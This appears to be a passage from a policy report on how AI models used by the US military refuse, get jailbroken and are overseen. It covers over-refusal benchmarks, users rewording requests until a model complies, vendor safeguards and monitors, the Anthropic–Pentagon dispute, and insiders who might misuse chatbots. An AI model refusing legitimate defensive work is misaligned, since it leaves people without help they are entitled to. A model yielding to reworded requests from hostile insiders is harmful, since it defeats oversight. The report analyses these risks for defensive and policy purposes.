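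The paper treats legitimacy as a property of the question, but it also depends on who asks. A Special Forces sergeant may have good reason to ask how a terrorist cell builds its devices. On GenAI.mil, the same question could come from any of well over a million card holders, including payroll clerks and contractors with interim cards. Refusing it might be sensible there, but would make a tool on a Special Forces team's own laptop useless. EdgeRunner builds for the second setting. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, said its software was in use on an overseas deployment with US Special Operations Command, according to Fox Business' *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use*.

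Saltsman is also one of the paper's authors, and its conclusion that the military needs models designed for it from the ground up is good for the company's business. The company did publish a very poor score for one of its own models, although that score also makes the later improvement look larger. The authors would remove only the behaviours that keep soldiers from their missions, and would keep many of the model's other limits.

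The results also can't be applied directly to GenAI.mil. The researchers tested public versions of the models, none newer than early 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from the models they supply to the Department, while OpenAI planned to keep its standard ones. If so, the table understates how often the Department's Gemini and Grok answer, and is more accurate for ChatGPT, at least as OpenAI planned the product in February. An operator can also give a model standing instructions that describe its users and their work, but the paper doesn't mention any in its tests.

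*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a second military benchmark, produced almost the opposite result. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. No model refused more than nine questions (1.7%). GPT-5 Mini, which had refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions, refused none of these. DeepSeek R1, the public model that answered the veterans' questions most often, had the second-highest refusal rate here, at 1.3%.

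ARMOR errs in the other direction. Its makers reviewed the questions by hand to keep violence out, and a model only had to pick one of three options, with the correct answer available in a published manual. Models still refused some questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because phrases such as "hostile intent" set off filters against violence. Johns and colleagues consider these few refusals serious because they tend to fall on high-stakes questions. ARMOR's low refusal rates are probably the better guide for the travel forms and summaries that make up much office work, and EdgeRunner's for a unit planning a raid.

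### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The requests came up during the students' work and were not written as test questions. All the students were defenders, so in principle every refusal was a mistake.

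The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague and evasive advice as refusal. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The models refused most often when the work required thinking like an attacker, with rates of 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a computer's settings) and 34.3% for analyzing malicious software. They refused no requests for help with reading logs.

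The researchers then looked for 11 words that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. Students who stated their authority, for example by saying they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% of the time against 11.6%). The models refused 50.0% of the requests that contained both one of the 11 words and a statement of authority.

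The last figure, 50.0%, is unreliable because it probably represents five refusals in ten requests. The published percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the words, and that about ten of those also stated the user's authority. The ratio of 2.72 is more reliable, but it doesn't prove that the words themselves caused the refusals. The paper calls the two groups of requests equivalent in meaning, yet students who analyse malicious software naturally use the words more often than students who read logs. The researchers' further analysis supports this doubt, because the words and the statements of authority predicted refusals little better than chance, whereas a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning predicted them well.

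The evidence on authority is somewhat better, because the researchers rewrote the requests without the statements, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Chance may explain part of that fall. Models often refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so if the researchers reran only the refused requests, some would have succeeded unchanged. The software that counted refusals also counted too many. In a sample of 200 responses, it found refusals in 50%, while human readers found them in 35%.

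The three models date from 2024, and later ones have not clearly solved the problem. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) cites a June 2026 episode in which stronger safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led to broad refusals of harmless work, including reading security materials and writing defensive code. Both papers argue that security work needs models that still allow legitimate uses, but neither measures how often a typical defender is refused.

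### A model that can't check who is asking

Anyone can type that they are authorised, and people who try to jailbreak a model often do. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign. Whether that reaction is reasonable depends on who uses the tool. Let *h* be the share of requests on a sensitive subject that come from hostile people, *a* the share of hostile people who claim authority, and *c* the share of honest people who do. The probability that someone who claims authority is hostile is then

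*P* = *h* × *a* / (*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *c*)

In another invented example, half of hostile users and one in twenty honest users claim authority. If 1% of the sensitive requests to a public chatbot are hostile, *P* is about 9%. If one in 10,000 is hostile on a defense tool, *P* is about 0.1%. The claim makes hostility roughly ten times as likely in both places, but hostility becomes likely enough to justify a refusal only on the public chatbot. A model trained for the public will react the same way in both places unless its developer or operator adjusts it.

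The Department's login system identifies each user, but the model receives only text. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, argues that authorisation should be "a first-class system signal, not just text in a prompt". A platform could, for instance, look up the user's job and send a bomb technician's questions to a model that refuses less often and a payroll clerk's to the standard one.

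Vouching for the user in the prompt would be simpler but weaker. Campbell and colleagues suspect it could even increase refusals, although they tested only statements by users. An outsider could also put the same claim in a poisoned document.

Refusals that depend on wording can also fail to stop hostile users. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested agents on web vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and found that their refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request and hardly at all on the setting in which the agents were to act. Such refusals stop a student who plainly names the attack she is investigating more reliably than they stop an attacker who words requests carefully.

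### What routine rewording does to the log

The security officer relied partly on the log to argue that there was little cause for concern, but a run of refused requests stands out there only if honest users rarely have several requests refused in a row.

Suppose 20,000 cleared people use a tool. In a given month, it refuses 1,000 of them something their job requires, and half of those reword the request until it works. Two hostile users also reword their requests until they work. A reviewer who pulls every case of repeated rewording gets 502 people, of whom 0.4% are hostile. If the operator cuts the mistaken refusals by 90%, the reviewer gets 52 people, of whom about 4% are hostile. The hostile users behave as before and the tool is no harder to jailbreak, but the reviewer now has a list short enough to work through.

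Half may be too high a guess, because many people give up. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied public chat logs in which the same model had refused some prompts and answered nearly identical ones, and compared what the users did next. In seven of the 13 model-and-log pairings with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who retried what the model had refused. The study counts any further message, so it can't show how many of the users who continued were rewording their requests.

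A staff officer with a deadline can't walk away from a chatbot's refusal as easily as a member of the public can. On GenAI.mil, she can put the question to another company's model, and each new attempt adds to the log. Or she can use a public chatbot on her own phone, and the Department may lose control of whatever she pastes in. Campbell writes that defenders "quietly work around the tools" that should help them.

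Better explanations won't fully make up for frequent refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of responses from an AI system. They liked refusals less than wrong answers, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information rather than safety. A safety refusal might well annoy people more, since it can sound like an accusation.

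The log is still useful when a model over-refuses, because a reviewer or software can compare the subject of a refused request with the person's work. Repeated questions about explosives are less suspicious from a bomb technician than from a payroll clerk. But over-refusal makes a simple count of failed attempts useless. It also teaches honest people to treat a refusal as a fault in the tool, so they may not stop to think when a refusal is right.

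A red team can make unnecessary refusals more common if it counts only the refusals it gets past. The obvious response to a successful jailbreak is a stricter safeguard, but *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that several defences against jailbreaks, especially those that use fixed rules or have a model check itself, often reject harmless requests. Testers can catch this by running legitimate requests before and after each change, preferably ones written by the tool's own users.

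## Limits aimed at the military's own users

Testers who run legitimate requests alongside jailbreaks need to know which requests are legitimate, and for defense tools that is in dispute. Some companies that supply the models want to rule out certain uses no matter who asks, while the Department insists on being free to use the models for anything lawful. Vetting users doesn't settle this dispute, because the limits may stop a loyal officer who is following orders.

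### The contract document with "minimal refusal rates"

The Department asked OpenAI for models that would decline its requests as rarely as possible, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026). The article cites a contract document, P00003, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The document expanded a 2025 prototype agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. OpenAI's tasks included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

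The government's account of the document then changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary for research and engineering, said it might be a draft, promised a full explanation of how it was released, and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, later said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

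OpenAI's denial is broader. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to the language. He said the Department proposed it, OpenAI rejected it, and the Department agreed to remove it.

If Evans is right, the Department did want such models, and the only open question is whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording. Both parties signed a separate paper on February 6 which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003, but a draft and a final text could share that number. An agency could easily release the wrong file. Still, neither party has produced the right one, so the denials have only their word behind them. OpenAI's February 27 contract update, which covers classified networks, has a section under the same heading, but the Department blacked out the text.

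Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals of the kind that the Army veterans' benchmark measured. A refusal rate alone can't distinguish the two. Let *u* be the share of requests that are unlawful, *t* the share of those that the model refuses, and *f* the share of lawful requests that it refuses by mistake. The overall refusal rate is then

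*R* = *u* × *t* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

Suppose one request in 1,000 is unlawful, and the model refuses 98% of those and 5% of the lawful ones. The overall refusal rate is then 5.1%. If the developer cuts mistaken refusals to 0.1% of lawful requests, the overall rate falls to 0.2%, and the model still refuses nearly every unlawful request. If the developer also stops the model from refusing unlawful requests, the overall rate falls only to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but whenever unlawful requests are rare, either model will meet a contract that specifies only a low refusal rate.

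### Who can change OpenAI's safeguards on classified networks

OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks on February 27 and announced it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company says it has "full discretion" over the safeguards around the model, which it calls its safety stack. It runs and updates the classifiers itself, and its cleared engineers and researchers stay involved. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI says it is not supplying versions with the guardrails off.

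On this account, only OpenAI can change the safeguards. If a filter blocks an officer's work, the Department has to ask the company to loosen it, and if a user finds a way past a filter, the company can close the gap without the Department's help. But this is the company's own description, and the contract passages it published cover how the Department may use the system, but not who controls the safeguards. The Department is also a large customer, so it could press OpenAI to loosen a filter even without formal power to change it.

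The published contract wording is weaker than the list of forbidden uses. It allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. But the published passage specifies an edition for only one rule, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

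On March 2, the company added wording that bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. In July, it repeated in a set of published principles that its contracts allow none of the three uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

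OpenAI said that other companies, unlike itself, had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's arrangement with the Department nearly fit that description.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares its safeguards with those of commercial Claude, which has three layers: training, a monitor that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

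The usage policy for the Department was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see the Department's prompts. A cleared user who wanted to use the model for either prohibited purpose might not have needed a jailbreak, unless the model's training made it refuse.

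The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth required similar wording in the Department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

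At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

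Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal paperwork came four days later.

Anthropic sued on March 9. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters story, reports both sides' positions. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. The Justice Department said the designation followed from the company's refusal to accept a contract term. It said this refusal left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and risked disabling military systems during operations.

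### What the courts decided

The legal journalist Roger Parloff explains that Hegseth made two designations under different laws, which led to two cases. In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the company didn't fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and denied it a hearing. She noted that the Department remains free to choose its supplier.

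The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had already prevented it from doing tasks government users requested. He reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, and that an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions does not pose that kind of threat.

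The two courts' findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict on whether a limit in a contract can appear as a refusal in the model. According to Lin's order, a deployed Claude model is fixed, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. Katsas was concerned with what the company might train into a model before delivery. The government made a similar argument in California, warning that Anthropic could secretly change a model in advance to match its own moral judgments.

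Testing would reduce that risk. Before the Department uses a new Claude model, it and the cloud providers test the model on prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise this testing. The tests would probably expose a refusal that affects common tasks, but could miss one that appears only in unusual situations, such as a particular kind of strike. The same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is inherently no riskier than other "black box" models.

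The California record contains little evidence that Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. A public model's refusal to answer questions about disease is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a weapons system.

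The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until the full court acts, the Department may keep Claude out of its systems.

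### The answer about the boat strike

When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, one user reportedly asked it about a strike much like a recent US military attack in which a second missile killed two survivors of the first. Wilkins reproduces the exchange in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*. The user asked the tool to suppose that he was a commander who had ordered a missile fired at a boat he suspected of carrying drugs, then ordered another to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. He asked whether any of this violated Department policy.

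The tool reportedly answered that several of the actions clearly violated policy and the law of armed conflict. It called the order to kill the survivors "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey".

The exchange is known from an anonymous Reddit post with a screenshot. Straight Arrow News, a news site, reported on the post and spoke to a military source with access to the platform. Wilkins says the source got a similar answer independently of the poster. The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth’s Own AI Bot Backfires on His Boat Strikes* says the source pointed reporters to the Reddit thread, and calls the interaction "alleged". If the source both supplied the thread and confirmed it, the confirmation is weaker evidence. Later coverage relies on Straight Arrow News's reporting, and nobody has published the platform's record of the exchange.

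The answer is probably genuine all the same, because it's the answer to expect from a model. The Department's Law of War Manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. But models can give different answers to the same question, so one or two reports don't show how reliably the tool gave this one.

Gemini, the only model on the platform at the time, also answered in full instead of refusing. Its reply was unwelcome to the Department's leadership, but a model with a minimal refusal rate could have given the same one. A commander who wanted a different answer wouldn't have needed a jailbreak, since he could have described the facts differently. The legality of the second strike depends on whether the survivors were helpless or still fighting, and the model had no way to check that.

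### Tests of refusals on legal grounds

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight leading models refuse requests that break international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war. The prompts explicitly asked for help violating these rules, such as advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most models refused more than 90% of the 322 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o each refused more than 98%, so each complied with about six at most.

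Mavi and colleagues also looked at whether refusals gave a reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an explanatory refusal rate of 80%. Adding a standard safety instruction to the prompt improved most models' explanations, and an operator such as the Department could do this without retraining the model. If a refusal identifies the rule an officer would apparently break, he can ask a military lawyer about it or see that the model has misread the situation.

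The high refusal rates apply mainly to requests that make their purpose clear. The researchers found continuing weaknesses when prompts used technical language or asked for code, and much military work takes that form. An officer who asks for software to rank a list of locations may never mention the people who live there. The researchers tested public models from 2025 or earlier. All 322 prompts called for a violation, so the results don't measure how often the models would refuse lawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* calls the refusals encouraging but fragile.

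ARMOR 2025, the multiple-choice benchmark that models almost never refused, instead tests whether a model knows what the law requires, so a good model answers its questions. The questions fall into 12 categories based on the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a common military description of how people make decisions. ARMOR 2025 concludes that the models still have critical gaps for military use. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise the right rule among three options, not that it notices the rule when a commander describes a strike without asking about the law.

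Neither benchmark tests whether a model that correctly refuses an unlawful request keeps refusing when an authorised user pressures it. A better test would use pairs of requests that differ only in a legally important fact. In one version, for example, the people in the water are still shooting, and in the other they have dropped their weapons. Military lawyers would label each version lawful or unlawful, and testers would push the model to comply with the unlawful one. A good model would answer the lawful request and keep refusing the unlawful one. A model that answers both or refuses both is reacting to the subject rather than the law.

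### Who should set the limits

The government's side argues that elected leaders, the law and the chain of command decide how the military fights. Voters can replace a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected the staff of an AI company. Katsas similarly considered it the Secretary's responsibility to weigh the dangers of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The practical argument is that an officer who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work, and a refusal written into it months earlier by someone who knew nothing of the operation could lead to deaths.

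Some critics of the Pentagon partly share this view. Khlaaf objects to loosening the safeguards, but she also told The Intercept that she worries about private corporations making decisions in war that are a state's responsibility.

A contract that allows all lawful uses is a weak limit, because the executive branch decides in practice what is lawful until a court rules otherwise, and few disputes about the use of a tool on a secret network will ever reach a court. The boat strike shows why this matters, since output from the Department's own tool reportedly described an act much like the one it had just carried out as illegal. A company that declines to sell for one purpose doesn't hold a veto in the ordinary sense, because the Department can buy elsewhere. Anthropic told the Department about its two limits in advance and offered to help it move to another supplier.

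In an October filing, 17 former officials from administrations of both parties argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Department dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The second side of the argument is whether the limits work at all. If any user can talk a model out of a refusal, the refusal upholds neither the law nor the contract, and the company is advertising a limit it can't enforce. The rival companies have made similar criticisms of each other. OpenAI calls its own approach stronger than a usage policy. Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information and that Lin's order describes. He was writing about a competitor that had just won the work, but both criticisms have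 some force.

A usage policy works only if the customer follows it or the company can check. Filters usually check one request at a time, so they can miss mass surveillance made up of requests that each look routine. For example, a unit could ask a tool to summarise one person's location records, which the unit has lawfully bought, and then repeat the request for 50,000 people. To catch this, someone must be able to see the whole volume of use and have the authority to object. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to do this if their access extends that far, but Anthropic could not, because it could see neither prompts nor risk scores.

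The argument is overstated on one point. Even if a determined user can get around a refusal, a hasty but honest user can still learn from it that there may be a legal problem. The reported answer about the boat could not have stopped anyone, but a pilot who read it before the mission might have asked for legal advice.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, one about who should write the limits and the other about whether users can evade them. A person can consistently want the Department to write the limits and want them to be hard to evade.

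### What a jailbreak would mean on each view

Suppose an analyst on the secret network has orders to compile a list of Americans who attended a demonstration. The model declines, so she rewords the request until it complies.

People who think the government should set the limits on these tools would judge a jailbreak by whether the user was carrying out a lawful order. If the order was lawful, the refusal was obstruction by the vendor, and the user worked around a defective product. The Defense Department would want the company to remove the refusal and would have little interest in making it harder to evade. If the order was unlawful, the refusal enforced a limit that the elected government had set, and both the user and whoever gave the order broke it. A user who had no order overrode the chain of command, as a vendor does when its model refuses a lawful one. On this view, the Department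 has its own reason to test refusals that express its rules.

For those who care mainly about whether the limits hold, the analyst's success shows that the limit was never real. It then matters whether anyone outside the Department finds out. Anthropic would not have known if she had used Claude Gov, but a classifier in OpenAI's system might flag the request. OpenAI could then update its filters or end the contract, which it says it could do if the government breached the terms. On this view, the Department has broken its agreement, whatever it decides to do about the analyst.

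The four conditions for harm also work differently when a superior gives the order. Vetting keeps motive rare by screening out disloyal people, but here a loyal analyst is following an order, and one order could give hundreds of users the same motive at once. The log records her attempts, but its readers may be the people who wanted the list.

A model's refusals usually don't stop leaders from getting what they want, because they can turn to another company's model, demand different contract terms, or give the job to human analysts. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors, and the draft shown to The Intercept suggests that the Department also asked for fewer refusals. Testing whether users can bypass refusals therefore does little to prevent misuse that the organisation itself wants. Contract terms that a company can verify, and oversight by courts and congressional committees that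 can see the records, address such misuse much more directly.

Jailbreak testing is more useful against a user who breaks the Department's own rules without its approval. To test for this, the Department would have to specify which of the model's refusals enforce rules it regards as its own, such as the law of war or the limits on domestic surveillance. Testers could then try to bypass those refusals and report any others to the vendor as faults.

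## Cleared people who turn hostile, and what a chatbot could add

A few people who break the Department's rules mean to do serious harm. The security officer who saw little danger in jailbreaks assumed that such a person would copy files or use a public chatbot at home, because either is easier than a jailbreak. Two recent cases fit that assumption. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, leaked classified documents that he could open with his own account. Matthew Livelsberger, a Special Forces soldier, used the public version of ChatGPT while planning an explosion in Las Vegas.

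### Jack Teixeira's account

Teixeira looked after classified workstations for an intelligence wing at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts and received a top-secret clearance for the job in 2021. From about January 2022 he shared classified material on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He ran hundreds of searches for documents unrelated to his duties, typed some of their contents into Discord, and posted images of hundreds more. The attorney general said he did it to impress anonymous friends on the internet. He pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

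The account Teixeira needed to maintain the top-secret network also let him read what was on it. In *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the Air Force Inspector General found that some personnel believed a clearance and an account entitled them to look at anything they could find on the network. Technicians need access to the network but not to the intelligence it holds. The unit had blurred this distinction by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered.

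Teixeira's colleagues noticed him reading intelligence, or showing knowledge he shouldn't have had, on four occasions between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. Superiors twice ordered him to stop. The first three incidents never reached the proper security official, and after the fourth, security officials received an account that greatly understated what had happened. The Inspector General concluded that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew, and that proper reports might have shortened the leak by several months. Nobody monitored what the night shift printed. Teixeira reportedly worried that someone would catch him copying text at work, so he took documents home and photographed them there.

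If that network had offered a chatbot, Teixeira could have asked it to summarise the latest reporting on the war in Ukraine. The model would have had no reason to refuse, because that's what an intelligence tool is for. He would have needed fewer searches and no jailbreak. The case can't show what he would have done with narrower access, because he never faced that barrier.

Other insiders also relied on the access their jobs gave them. Pistillo and colleagues' examples include Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied undetected for decades. More recently, prosecutors indicted a former Marine intelligence analyst on allegations that he sent out papers with near-verbatim excerpts from classified documents. The indictment says his duties gave him authorised access to such material, according to Mint's *Who is Seth Chambers, ex-Marine Intel analyst*. He has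 not been convicted.

### Matthew Livelsberger's questions

Livelsberger was a master sergeant on leave from his Special Forces unit, whose members ordinarily hold clearances. On January 1, 2025, he drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck filled with fireworks and fuel to the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, where he shot himself and the truck exploded. Police first said that seven bystanders were injured but gave six in their final report, as described in *Questions grow about soldier's Tesla Cybertruck attack at Trump Las Vegas hotel* (Bussey, 2025).

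In the days before the attack, he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy guns and fireworks. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game changer" and the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts.

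The evidence favours OpenAI's description. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) reports that ChatGPT still answered the same questions after the attack and that the answers didn't appear to be restricted, so the suspect probably had no refusal to get past. A search engine would have served him nearly as well, and as a Special Forces soldier he may already have known much of what ChatGPT told him. The sheriff's remark is a fair description of how people now plan crimes, but it is weak evidence of how much the chatbot added.

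The Livelsberger case clearly meets two of the four conditions for harm from a jailbreak: motive and escape from detection. Police extracted his chat history from a phone after his death, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion*. When asked whether an agency could have flagged the questions in time, McMahill said he didn't believe that capability existed (Scripps News' *Investigators*). He also said that Livelsberger had no criminal history and was not on the FBI's radar. The FBI thought Livelsberger probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, and the Army confirmed that he had received counselling. Vetting can easily miss such a decline, or detect it without foreseeing violence.

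GenAI.mil didn't open until eleven months after the attack, so we can't tell from this case whether he would have used an internal tool. Such a tool would have recorded each question under his name, but a reviewer might not have reacted. Checking whether a question fits the person's job works well for a payroll clerk who asks about explosives but badly for a Special Forces soldier. His question about buying a phone without giving his identity would have stood out more. He also had no reason to choose a monitored tool while a public one was answering his questions.

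### Eoyang's case for guardrails against authorised users

Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, thinks internal tools should be ready for cleared users who turn hostile. In her September 2025 Defense One article, *Military AI needs guardrails*, she accepts that some commercial limits make no sense for soldiers, such as those that discourage users from killing people. But she warns that removing all commercial limits without suitable replacements could have severe consequences, partly because some dangers come from authorised users.

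She imagines a disgruntled service member who asks a tool for a plan to evade security and sell classified data, and another who uses it to run a ransomware campaign from military computers. She argues that guardrails could set off an alarm when a user tries something the military would want to stop or punish. She wants the Department and AI companies to build models that detect such behaviour as it happens, and to decide which requests the tool should block, redirect to a safer answer, or report to the user's command.

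Her argument challenges the security officer's claim that a cleared insider has little to gain from a chatbot. She notes that Snowden took years to learn the National Security Agency's systems in depth, whereas a tool trained on the military's networks could help a novice find the loopholes. Teixeira had no trouble getting documents but was poor at hiding it, and colleagues saw him taking notes. Good advice on avoiding notice might have let him continue longer. A model should refuse to give that advice, so a jailbreak could do real harm here.

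How much harm the tool could add depends on the information it can access. A public chatbot can already give a hostile insider general advice on secrecy. Local knowledge, such as which activity the monitoring software ignores, would be more valuable, but most users don't need a tool that can read documents containing it.

Eoyang's cases are hypothetical, except for a ransomware campaign in which someone manipulated Anthropic's Claude. There appears to be no public case of a cleared user jailbreaking an internal defense tool. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the tools are new, the Department has reasons to keep an incident quiet, and prosecutions are slow. The former Marine analyst was indicted about three years after the alleged disclosures of December 2022 and April 2023. At that pace, an insider who jailbroke GenAI.mil in its first month might not appear in court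 until 2028.

The usual reply to Eoyang is that access control and logging would handle these insiders better than refusals do. Access control limits what a hostile person can reach, no matter how they word a request. Logging records every request, including the many harmful ones that a model would have no reason to refuse. Teixeira's case supports both points but also shows how each control can fail.

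### What a jailbreak can retrieve

A chatbot that answers from an organisation's documents typically works in four steps:

1. The user types a question.
2. Software turns the question into a search and runs it with the permissions of some account.
3. The software adds the passages it finds to the model's input.
4. The model writes an answer based on them.

A jailbreak changes what the model does with its input. If the model is an agent that chooses its own searches, a jailbreak may change those too. In either case, the account's permissions determine what a search can return.

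A jailbreak can expose, at most, the documents that the tool can search on a user's behalf but that the user's own account can't open. If the tool searches with the user's own permissions, a jailbreak yields no document that the user couldn't already open.

If *T* is larger than *U*, a user may not need a jailbreak. Suppose a supply clerk asks why another battalion's trucks are late, and the tool's search account can read that battalion's files. The model has no list of who may see what, and the question is routine, so it answers. A jailbreak matters only if someone has instructed the model to withhold those files.

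Teixeira leaked documents that were in *U* but not in *K*. A tool that perfectly followed the rule of showing him only what his account could open would have shown him all of them. When the Air Force disciplined 15 people over the leak, it called clearance and need-to-know "two fundamentally distinct concepts" in a statement quoted by Defense One (2023). A retrieval tool can enforce that distinction only if the permissions it uses already reflect it.

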